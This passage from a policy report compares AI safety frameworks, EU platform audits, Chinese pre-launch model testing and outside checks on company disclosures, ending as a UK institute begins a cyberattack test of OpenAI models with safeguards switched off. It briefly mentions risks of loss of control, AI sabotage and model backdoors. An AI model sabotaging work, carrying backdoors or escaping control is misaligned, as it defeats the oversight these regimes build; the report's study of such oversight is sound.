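Other organisations have graded the same developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Its July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it includes frameworks from the first five months of SB 53.

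| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings differ only over Meta and Google DeepMind. An earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, put them much further apart, giving Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating counts. Meta's framework sets out explicit scenarios of how a model could lead to catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Ratings that also count safety research and model reports favour Google DeepMind, which publishes more of both.

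That cannot fully explain the gap in the table, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. But the Institute used its own panel for the grading. Seven experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades. The panel also read newer versions of the frameworks than SaferAI did, and it considered more than the frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud had published none, yet each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. SaferAI's scores are therefore better suited to a regulator who wants to know what a company has promised, while the Institute's grades are closer to an informed opinion of the company.

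Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and May 2024, measures how open developers are about their models in general. A developer could score well by documenting its models thoroughly, even if it had no plan for handling a dangerous one.

All of these ratings depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. Agreement between two ratings therefore shows that readers understood the documents similarly, not that the documents are accurate.

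### After publication became mandatory

Companies were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with one in November 2025, more than double the number a year before, and all had published voluntarily. Because of the law, some developers now have two frameworks.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company uses the framework to comply with the law, and it covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains Anthropic's voluntary statement of what best practice should be. Stelling and colleagues had both documents but scored version 2.2 of the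 voluntary policy because they judged it more comprehensive. Their scores therefore do not cover the frameworks written for SB 53 or the next version of Anthropic's policy, and the median of 18 per cent describes the period when frameworks were voluntary.

Anthropic argued in the same announcement that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, on 24 February 2026, it released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer.

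Anthropic explained this change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast that with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But SB 53 had little bearing on the change, because a promise to pause is not among the ten matters that the legally required framework must address. A developer can put its firmest promises in a voluntary document and later withdraw them, probably without breaching the law.

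Version 3.0 also added things a regulator might want. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules for redacting these reports and for choosing outside reviewers. Since April, a trust separate from the company's board of directors has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

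Anthropic also keeps a dated log of changes to the roadmap. In one entry, the company says it increasingly doubts that isolated computer networks, one of its security goals, will be feasible in the next one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. No outsider could have guessed this, and an official responsible for the security of model weights could respond by asking what will protect them instead.

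By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its framework, the fourth version in three months. It published each of the three updates with the changes marked. One clarified that a threshold about doubling the pace of progress referred to AI capabilities as a whole, not to the productivity of researchers. Another revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can see what changed in that threshold, but they can't judge from that phrase whether the new version is safer than the old one.

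OpenAI also keeps two documents. It describes its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and on 28 May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU. The newer document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths because it takes its main definition of severe harm from the California statute, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

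OpenAI's new document is looser where SB 53 gives no number. It sorts models into three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but does not list the safeguards that each tier requires. Its second CBRN tier covers models that give novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as competitors release better models, but "meaningful" has the same problem as Anthropic's "significantly". SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors. OpenAI addresses this by writing that it "may solicit" their input, which would be true even if it consulted nobody.

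OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material update, as the statute requires. This is the clearest improvement over the voluntary period, when xAI and Google DeepMind could remove a commitment and others would have to compare versions to find out. OpenAI's document is only a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office is entitled to the full text, so it may know which safeguards belong to which tier, but California has no routine way to find out.

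The Future of Life Institute found that leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these often still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. Its panel objected that OpenAI's leaders can override their own safety advisers, and that xAI's framework doesn't link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The evidence so far suggests that regulation has led developers to publish frameworks and include some of the details, but not to make the commitments that would be hardest to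 keep.

### Frameworks as a way for companies to learn

These criticisms assume that a framework exists to hold the company that wrote it accountable. Stelling and colleagues point out that it may have another purpose, which is to help the company learn. Nobody yet knows how best to manage these risks, and a company that writes down its current approach, tries it and revises it may learn faster than one bound to its first guess. On this view, a company that writes "we may" is often just being honest about its uncertainty. Rigid commitments can even distort a company's judgement, because staff who know that a finding will trigger an expensive safeguard have a reason to avoid making it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to outside accountability. Coglianese and Lazer made much the same case for safety plans in food and chemical plants.

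Anthropic's history gives the argument some support. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which could make a model look less capable than it was. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. An outsider could see the longer interval as a sensible lesson or as a company relaxing a rule it had broken, but the admission was specific. SB 53 may make such admissions rarer, because admitting a breach of the legally required framework can now lead to a fine.

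The argument for flexibility does not justify every low score. A company using its framework to learn would record what it had learned, but the deletions at xAI and Google DeepMind were unexplained, so people outside those companies learned nothing from them. A company can also learn while specifying who makes decisions and running internal audits, which are an ordinary way to discover that procedures are not working. The argument is good for thresholds and safeguards, where the science is unsettled, but weak for governance, where the twelve companies fell furthest short of what their competitors had already written.

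## What independent auditors of EU platforms checked and left unchecked

Few frontier developers have promised outside audits of their frameworks. The DSA has required yearly audits of very large platforms from the start, and platforms are now publishing the third round of audit reports. Neither China nor California has anything comparable, so these reports are the best evidence of what an outside auditor adds to a company's own account.

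The auditors added the most information where they could count something or look it up, and they found wrong figures, late notices and missing records. They added much less about whether a platform had understood its systemic risks or reduced them. Even so, *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) judged the first audits more useful on average than the risk reports published with them.

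### From the contract to the implementation report

The detailed rules are in a delegated regulation, which the Commission can revise more easily than the DSA itself. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. The platform chooses and pays an auditor. They sign a contract that sets out the obligations to be audited, the auditor's access and the timetable.
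2. The platform hands over its benchmarks, meaning its own definitions of terms such as "promptly", and opens its data, systems, staff and premises to the auditor. The auditor sets the criteria for judging each obligation.
3. The auditor gathers evidence, often from samples. The samples must be representative, and the platform may not interfere in choosing them.
4. The auditor gives a conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor without enough evidence to decide gives no conclusion and explains why.
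5. The platform answers any recommendations in its implementation report. The audit firm Forvis Mazars pointed out that the draft rules did not specify whether an auditor should check this answer.

Auditors can test a platform's controls or its results. Suppose a platform must send a receipt to everyone who reports illegal content. An auditor can test the control by checking that the software is set up to send receipts and that staff would notice a failure, or test the results by picking 60 past reports and checking that each got a receipt. About 80 per cent of the procedures in the first round tested results, alone or in combination with controls, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Many platforms' controls were too new for auditors to rely on.

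Each conclusion must carry "reasonable assurance", which the delegated regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of certainty, based on sufficient evidence. The auditor must be confident enough to state that the platform complies, whereas under the weaker "limited assurance" it states only that it found no sign of a breach. Zornetta notes that there are few precedents for applying reasonable assurance to anything as hard to measure as a platform's internal systems. Seventeen of the first nineteen audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of non-financial matters. It covers how to plan an audit and collect evidence, but auditors had to decide for themselves what makes a good risk assessment.

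### Results of the three rounds

Three large accounting firms conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and five Google services, including YouTube. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited AliExpress, Amazon and TikTok. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has a commercial interest in them, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

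| | First round, published late 2024 | Second round, published late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with an audit report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The share of negative conclusions nearly halved, yet most services still failed overall, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counted 178 obligations, of which 109 were out of scope for the average service. If each of the remaining 69 had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, about 99 services in 100 would fail overall. The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for deciding which platform to investigate, so officials have to read the conclusions on individual obligations.

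These vary widely, as KPMG's figures for the second round show.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities a point of contact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Publish user numbers | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Publish figures on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
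| Tell people who report content what was decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Platforms' audit results in the table are far better for assessing risks to society than for sending notices on time, more likely because of what auditors can test than because of how well platforms perform. An auditor can open a sample of notices and see that some are late or leave out the right to appeal, but has no such test for a weak risk assessment. An auditor can also express doubts without finding a breach by choosing "positive with comments".

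Auditors made their firmest findings of the first round by testing what companies reported against internal records. Readers of the published documents could not have discovered these problems. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published. Booking.com had misreported how many orders it received from governments about unsafe or illegal products. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems behind its transparency report, so its auditor could not confirm the figures.

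There are no comparable totals for the third round yet. Scott and Jahangir reported that, in one early result, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

### Can an auditor tell whether a risk assessment is diligent?

Under the delegated regulation, auditors judge whether a platform has "diligently identified, analyzed, and assessed" its systemic risks. They also judge whether its measures against those risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but the regulation gives no thresholds for these terms.

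The Commission's database of moderation decisions is easier to audit. Platforms must send it a statement of reasons whenever they restrict content, so an auditor can compare a platform's log with the database and count the missing statements. Zornetta found that few auditors in the first round had systematically compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports. In the second round, auditors found both duplicate and missing statements.

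Auditors can also easily check a deadline once it has been set. The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. An auditor can calculate from timestamps how many complaints met that limit. If Facebook had chosen 30 days, the same calculation would have measured compliance with a much weaker rule. Deloitte found that some benchmarks varied significantly because platforms had interpreted terms differently. KPMG found many benchmarks ambiguous or hard to audit.

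During the consultation on the delegated regulation, major audit firms objected to setting the criteria themselves. They argued that this would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence. Holznagel replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, University of Amsterdam) that auditors cannot assess compliance with a law without interpreting it. On this view, some disagreement between auditors is useful, much like disagreement between lower courts.

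The firms have a good case where the law sets no standard. For example, nobody has established how much harm makes a risk "medium" instead of "low". But an auditor can check whether a platform analysed each of the factors that Article 34 lists, such as its recommendation algorithms, and whether it has evidence for its conclusions. These checks would not prove that an assessment was right, but they would expose some assessments that were plainly not diligent.

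### How EY audited Facebook and YouTube

Holznagel found five faults in the first audits and used EY's work on Facebook and YouTube as the main examples.

The most visible fault was that auditors skipped obligations under investigation. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on risk assessment, protection of minors and manipulative design, reasoning that the Commission's open investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's obligations.

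Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Albert thinks the unstated reason is that an auditor who clears a platform could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later finds a breach.

That worry is understandable but a weak reason for leaving the obligation out altogether. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this omission, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. EY could have described what it found and warned that the Commission might know more. Instead, its audit left out the obligations that mattered most to officials at the time.

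EY also avoided saying what the law required. It copied its audit criteria from the text of the DSA and added any definitions Meta had supplied. Its contract with Meta stated that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on after a user chose it. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suggests this was because EY had never asked whether the law requires the choice to last.

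Platforms may not show users advertising based on profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which examined the audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, points out that Meta's audit defined this by the user's stated age. Under that definition, a platform can show such advertising to a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 and still comply.

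The auditors did little testing, or at least described little. EY wrote that it checked whether Facebook confirms reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a receipt followed. If Facebook failed to send 5 per cent of receipts, a single test would miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, while a random sample of 60 would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. EY may have tested more than it described, and the confidential annexes may contain the details.

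EY changed YouTube's recommendation settings and saw that the results changed, but did not report by how much. It also stated that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate, so an official could not tell whether YouTube misclassified one child in a hundred or one in five.

KPMG was more candid about TikTok, acknowledging that it could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its algorithms. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube's poorly supported claims received positive ones. If regulators take these results at face value, a platform has a reason to prefer an auditor who checks less closely or admits fewer limits.

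EY mostly checked YouTube's procedures for assessing systemic risk. It inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but gave no sign of having questioned the criteria or estimated any risk itself. Other auditors also focused mostly on procedure. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered one.

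EY compared YouTube's code and internal documents with its public explanation of its recommendation algorithms and found that the main factors matched. But EY declined to give any assurance on the algorithms' "design, operation, and monitoring", saying that they may not work consistently or as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel argues that this possibility is a reason to test the algorithms. The delegated regulation requires such tests only where an auditor still has "reasonable doubts", so an auditor who has not looked for problems may never have to run one.

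### Why X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting's audit of X shows that a paid auditor can give conclusions on obligations under investigation. FTI was also the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affected risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it.

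FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X had described the policy only as a protection. FTI expected X to consider it as a possible risk too, since the posts stay online and may still do harm. FTI made this judgement about the substance of a risk without an official standard.

X refused to carry out these recommendations, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating, and the negative conclusions on X's individual obligations disappeared. Someone comparing the two rounds could mistake this for better compliance.

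The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and Albert notes that other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. X's motive for the change can also only be inferred. But the case reveals a gap in the DSA's safeguards, which do not stop a platform from replacing an auditor after a critical report. They limit an auditor's fees, its other business with the platform and the length of the relationship.

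Few firms could replace the current auditors, because the work requires expertise in risk management, technology and the DSA's systemic risks. Zornetta adds that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited. Although the platforms pay them, auditors don't always side with the platforms, given how many negative opinions they issue. Payment probably influences auditors most where the rules let them avoid a judgement.

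### The faults that lasted into later rounds

In the second round, auditors still left large gaps because of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, and about a sixth of services received no conclusion on their risk assessments or measures. In December 2025, Albert wrote that the Commission had not yet formally addressed the practice of withholding conclusions during open investigations.

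Auditors still disclosed their testing methods inconsistently, and KPMG found no common approach to testing the protection of minors. More platforms had set up a framework for assessing risk, but many still had not linked their measures to anything measurable. KPMG attributed the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective wording of Articles 34 and 35, and called for more guidance.

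Between 13 and 25 per cent of auditors' conclusions on the obligations for recommendation algorithms were negative in the first round, and none were in the second. But these obligations concern what platforms tell users and which options they offer, so a platform could meet all of them while its algorithm promoted harmful videos. Many platforms also still did not explain clearly how much weight their algorithms gave each factor.

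Some auditors made firmer judgements. Auditors gave one service a negative conclusion for manipulative design because of its endless scrolling and time-limited offers. They also found technical errors that had occasionally let platforms show advertisements to users under 18.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors may make such judgements easier. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicted that they would serve as benchmarks in the third round, although they are not binding. However, FTI reached its first negative conclusion on Pornhub before the guidelines had had much time to influence audits, so an auditor willing to interpret the law did not have to wait for them.

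### How far a regulator can rely on an opinion

A negative audit conclusion gives officials a specific problem to pursue, and the platform replies within a month. The conclusion does not establish a breach, because the Commission must make its own legal finding. In Zalando's case, officials could ask for the underlying data and repeat the calculation.

A positive conclusion is more trustworthy when the auditor had records to test, but it can still be wrong. Although FTI criticized X, it concluded from the company's internal processes that X gave researchers proper access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. A positive conclusion on a risk assessment usually shows only that the platform had a documented process and followed it.

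Officials should also check which obligations a compliance percentage leaves out. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta's audit results showed full compliance with over 90 per cent of the 54 provisions evaluated. Zornetta's figures for Instagram show how such a number can arise. EY found that Instagram fully met 50 obligations and partly met 4, and it gave no verdict on 14 because of investigations. Full compliance is 93 per cent without those 14 and 74 per cent with them. KPMG's shares of positive and negative conclusions across all services also leave out obligations that received no verdict.

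The benchmarks in the audit reports can be useful regardless of the auditor's conclusion. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's audit report revealed that the company's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour geographical block. Officials can decide whether that is too lenient, even if they don't rely on the opinion of the auditor, EY, about Facebook's compliance.

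## Direct tests and outside data as checks on company statements

The auditors of EU platforms worked mostly from records the platforms gave them. Officials and researchers can also test a system themselves or compare a company's figures with another source. Chinese officials test new generative AI models before the public can use them, but do not publish the results. Academics in Europe have compared Instagram's disclosures with one another. A British government institute has tested two models that OpenAI rated as dangerous.

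### How Chinese officials test a model before launch

An ordinary algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to ChinaTalk's interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Large-model filing is much harder because officials try out the model.

Besides filing its self-assessment, test questions and other documents, the company creates test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply, but some may be stuck repeating this process for a long time.

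The retuning suggests that officials learn something from direct testing that they don't learn from the paperwork. A company has little reason to submit a model that fails its own tests. If officials still ask for changes, they have probably found answers that the self-assessment missed, or applied a stricter standard than the company did. People outside the process can't tell how often this happens, because the CAC publishes only the successful filings. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and found that about 45 per cent had completed the procedure. The others had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

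The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some said the provincial offices run the tests, some said these offices only forward documents to the central CAC, and some said the CAC had hired outside agencies. They all expected the tests to focus on forbidden content.

Scholars also disagree about whether the procedure is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For large-model filing, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view. A regulator that can try a product before launch and keep it off the market is licensing it, whatever the rules call the procedure. Pi and colleagues also describe the system as pre-market approval. Zhang's description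 better fits the lighter procedure now open to apps that use a model someone else has filed.

Licensing requires an official to use the test results to decide whether the model may launch, whereas a registration document can sit in a database without anyone acting on it.

### What a model has to pass

Since November 2025, China's national standard on generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has given companies and officials a detailed benchmark for these tests. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting terrorism or pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and seriously inaccurate answers in services such as medical information.

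| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

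The third test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Its questions must cover sensitive but legitimate subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

The 90 per cent mark is in the main text of the standard. The other figures in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference", so a company or an official could presumably use another method. Even so, these are the most specific and verifiable safety requirements of any regime covered so far. None of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that SaferAI scored set a pass mark for its safeguards against misuse.

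A model can still pass with a serious weakness because each test combines many risks in one score. The main bank needs only 50 questions on each type of discrimination or violation of core values. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 50 questions on one of these risks and answered the other 1,950 safely would score 97.5 per cent on the full bank, well above the pass mark. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of the same risks, so a model that answered all 20 on one risk and refused the other 480 would also pass, with 96 per cent.

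Companies also write their own question banks. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If a company tunes its model on the questions it later uses for its assessment, a high score may be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. Officials with a test account can ask questions the company has never seen, so their test is more informative than the company's score.

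The list of 31 risks has no category for help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, which are the catastrophic risks in California's law. Instructions for making a weapon might count as content that other laws prohibit, but a company could meet every minimum in the table without asking any questions about them.

Others have tested some of these abilities in Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight (downloadable) models. According to AISI, they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A Chinese official who followed only the national standard would not have learned this.

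An official's test can also go out of date. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment in-house after an important update, but does not require officials to test the model again.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but the companies also helped set the pass marks for their own products.

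### Whether the CAC can keep up

Sheehan and Du doubted in 2022 that the CAC had the expertise to understand what companies were filing. They cited a report of a meeting in which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple wording to explain themselves to the regulator.

This second-hand account of a single meeting, held before large-model filing existed, is weak evidence about the CAC today. Judging a chatbot's answers also takes less technical knowledge than understanding a recommendation algorithm, since an official can recognise a forbidden political statement without knowing how the model produced it. The anecdote is more worrying for other parts of the 2025 standard, such as the search for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

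The number of filings may be a bigger problem than a lack of expertise. One lawyer told ChinaTalk in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. Only 190 models had completed it then. The total has since passed 1,200, with about 50 approvals a month in 2026. At that rate, officials reading the standard's minimum samples by hand would have to check 1,600 answers per service, or about 80,000 a month.

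Provincial offices and outside agencies could share that work, and software could do some of it. But the faster pace might also mean that officials test less or rely more on the companies' own results. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the procedure and reduce its cost to companies.

Officials also check services after launch instead of relying entirely on what companies file. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that in April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products after inspectors found that they had not labelled AI-generated content effectively. The products were the video editor CapCut, the Catbox app and the image and video generator Dreamina. However, a missing label is easy to see, so finding one is little evidence that officials could find a fault inside a model.

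### Instagram's figures against the EU's database

Researchers in the EU can compare some of a platform's disclosures without its help. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, did this for Instagram, using its first four transparency reports (which give half-yearly totals for content moderation), its entries in the Commission's database of moderation decisions, its 2024 risk report and its first audit report. They checked whether the figures within each report added up, whether different disclosures agreed, and whether the numbers changed plausibly over time.

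The clearest discrepancy was in the number of accounts that Instagram had terminated.

| Period | Transparency report | Commission's database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% lower |
| April to September 2024 | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% lower |
| Period of the fourth report | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% higher |

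Someone reading only the transparency reports would not have known about these gaps. The gaps do not prove that Instagram misreported anything, because "terminations" in the reports and "account restrictions" in the database may cover different decisions. Instagram may also have entered some decisions late. Over the three periods together, the database total is only about 13 per cent lower than the reported total, which is the pattern late entries would tend to produce. An official could ask Meta which explanation is right.

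Sekwenz and colleagues also list a gap of 9.4 million for the first report, but this figure means little because the database opened only in late September 2023. They acknowledge that they could not properly compare the first report with the database.

Their check of the totals within each report is less damaging than it looks. In the first report, the listed categories of removed content add up to 4.9 million items, while the total is 76.3 million. The total row is labelled as including "other violations", so this is not an arithmetic error, but it left readers with no explanation for 94 per cent of the removals. Much of the missing content may have been spam, which first appeared as a category in the second report, with 29.6 million removals. The unexplained share then fell to 4 per cent. (For the fourth report, the study gives a remainder of 147,746 items, but its own table implies 92,702.)

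Instagram's removals for child nudity and physical abuse rose from about 23,000 to 133,000 between the second and third reports, while the number it removed automatically fell by 24 per cent. More human review or a change in definitions could explain this, but Instagram did not give a reason.

Instagram's risk report describes measures against election interference, but Sekwenz and colleagues found no matching category in the transparency reports or the database, so nobody could use these figures to check whether the measures had worked. Nor could anyone use them to check Instagram's efforts to show borderline content to fewer people, because its moderation totals do not include those efforts.

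All of this evidence comes from one platform and predates July 2025, when the EU's standard reporting templates became mandatory, so later figures may be easier to compare. Even with better templates, Instagram's transparency reports and database entries could agree and still be wrong, because Instagram supplies both.

### Sampling what users see

An auditor who wants to know how much harmful content is on a platform can look at a sample of it. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, propose doing this separately for each systemic risk. To examine a risk to an election, for example, an auditor might:

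1. Choose a relevant group of posts, such as German-language videos from the weeks before the vote.
2. Draw one sample from everything users uploaded and another from what remained after moderation.
3. Have at least two people judge each video, using written criteria for that risk, and measure how often they agree.
4. Send disagreements to a panel of experts.

Comparing the two samples would show what moderation achieved. If 4 per cent of uploaded videos broke the rules but only 1 per cent of those remaining after moderation did, the platform had removed about three-quarters of the violations. Readers who looked for results like this in the EU risk reports rarely found them.

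Some platforms already take samples. Of the 19 sets of reports that Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues compared, Snapchat's gave the most detail. Snapchat draws a random sample every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules, with a margin of error of 5 per cent. If that means percentage points, a result of 1 per cent could not rule out a true figure of 6 per cent. YouTube estimates how many violations its systems miss, but did not publish its sample sizes.

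Auditors often used very small samples. EY's method was to test 25 cases when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 40 if it found an exception. Deloitte tested 16 notices in one check on Zalando. Samples of this size can reveal a fault that affects a large share of notices, but they will usually miss a rare kind of harmful content. If one video in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 25 has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, and an auditor would need about 3,000 videos for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

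Choosing a narrower group of videos makes the task easier. If one in 50 videos that the platform recommends to teenagers who search for diets is harmful, a sample of about 150 would be enough. The result would apply only to that group, though, and an auditor who chose the wrong group could miss the problem.

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues did not test their method on a platform. Coders may disagree about what counts as harmful, and a post such as "yes, let's do that" may be innocent or hateful depending on the conversation around it. A late sample would also underestimate what users saw, because posts disappear. In Twitter research cited in the paper, about 2 per cent of posts became unavailable each month over the first year and a half.

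Outsiders have a bigger problem, because only the platform can supply a sample of content from before moderation. Article 40 of the DSA is meant to help by letting researchers vetted by a national regulator request unpublished data to study systemic risks. It also requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. The Commission's detailed rules for requesting unpublished data took effect in October 2025.

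Researchers' access to public data has depended heavily on the platforms. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and the Commission has questioned researchers' access at X and Temu. A vetted researcher could now, in principle, ask for the deleted posts that the sampling method needs. That would let regulators check moderation using evidence from someone the platform does not pay.

### The British test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

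Developers of frontier models also rate the dangers of their own products. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical". A model gets this rating if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out this level. It later rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical.

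AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) described an outside test of whether the models could find and carry out a cyberattack on their own. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately planted no way in. It then switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

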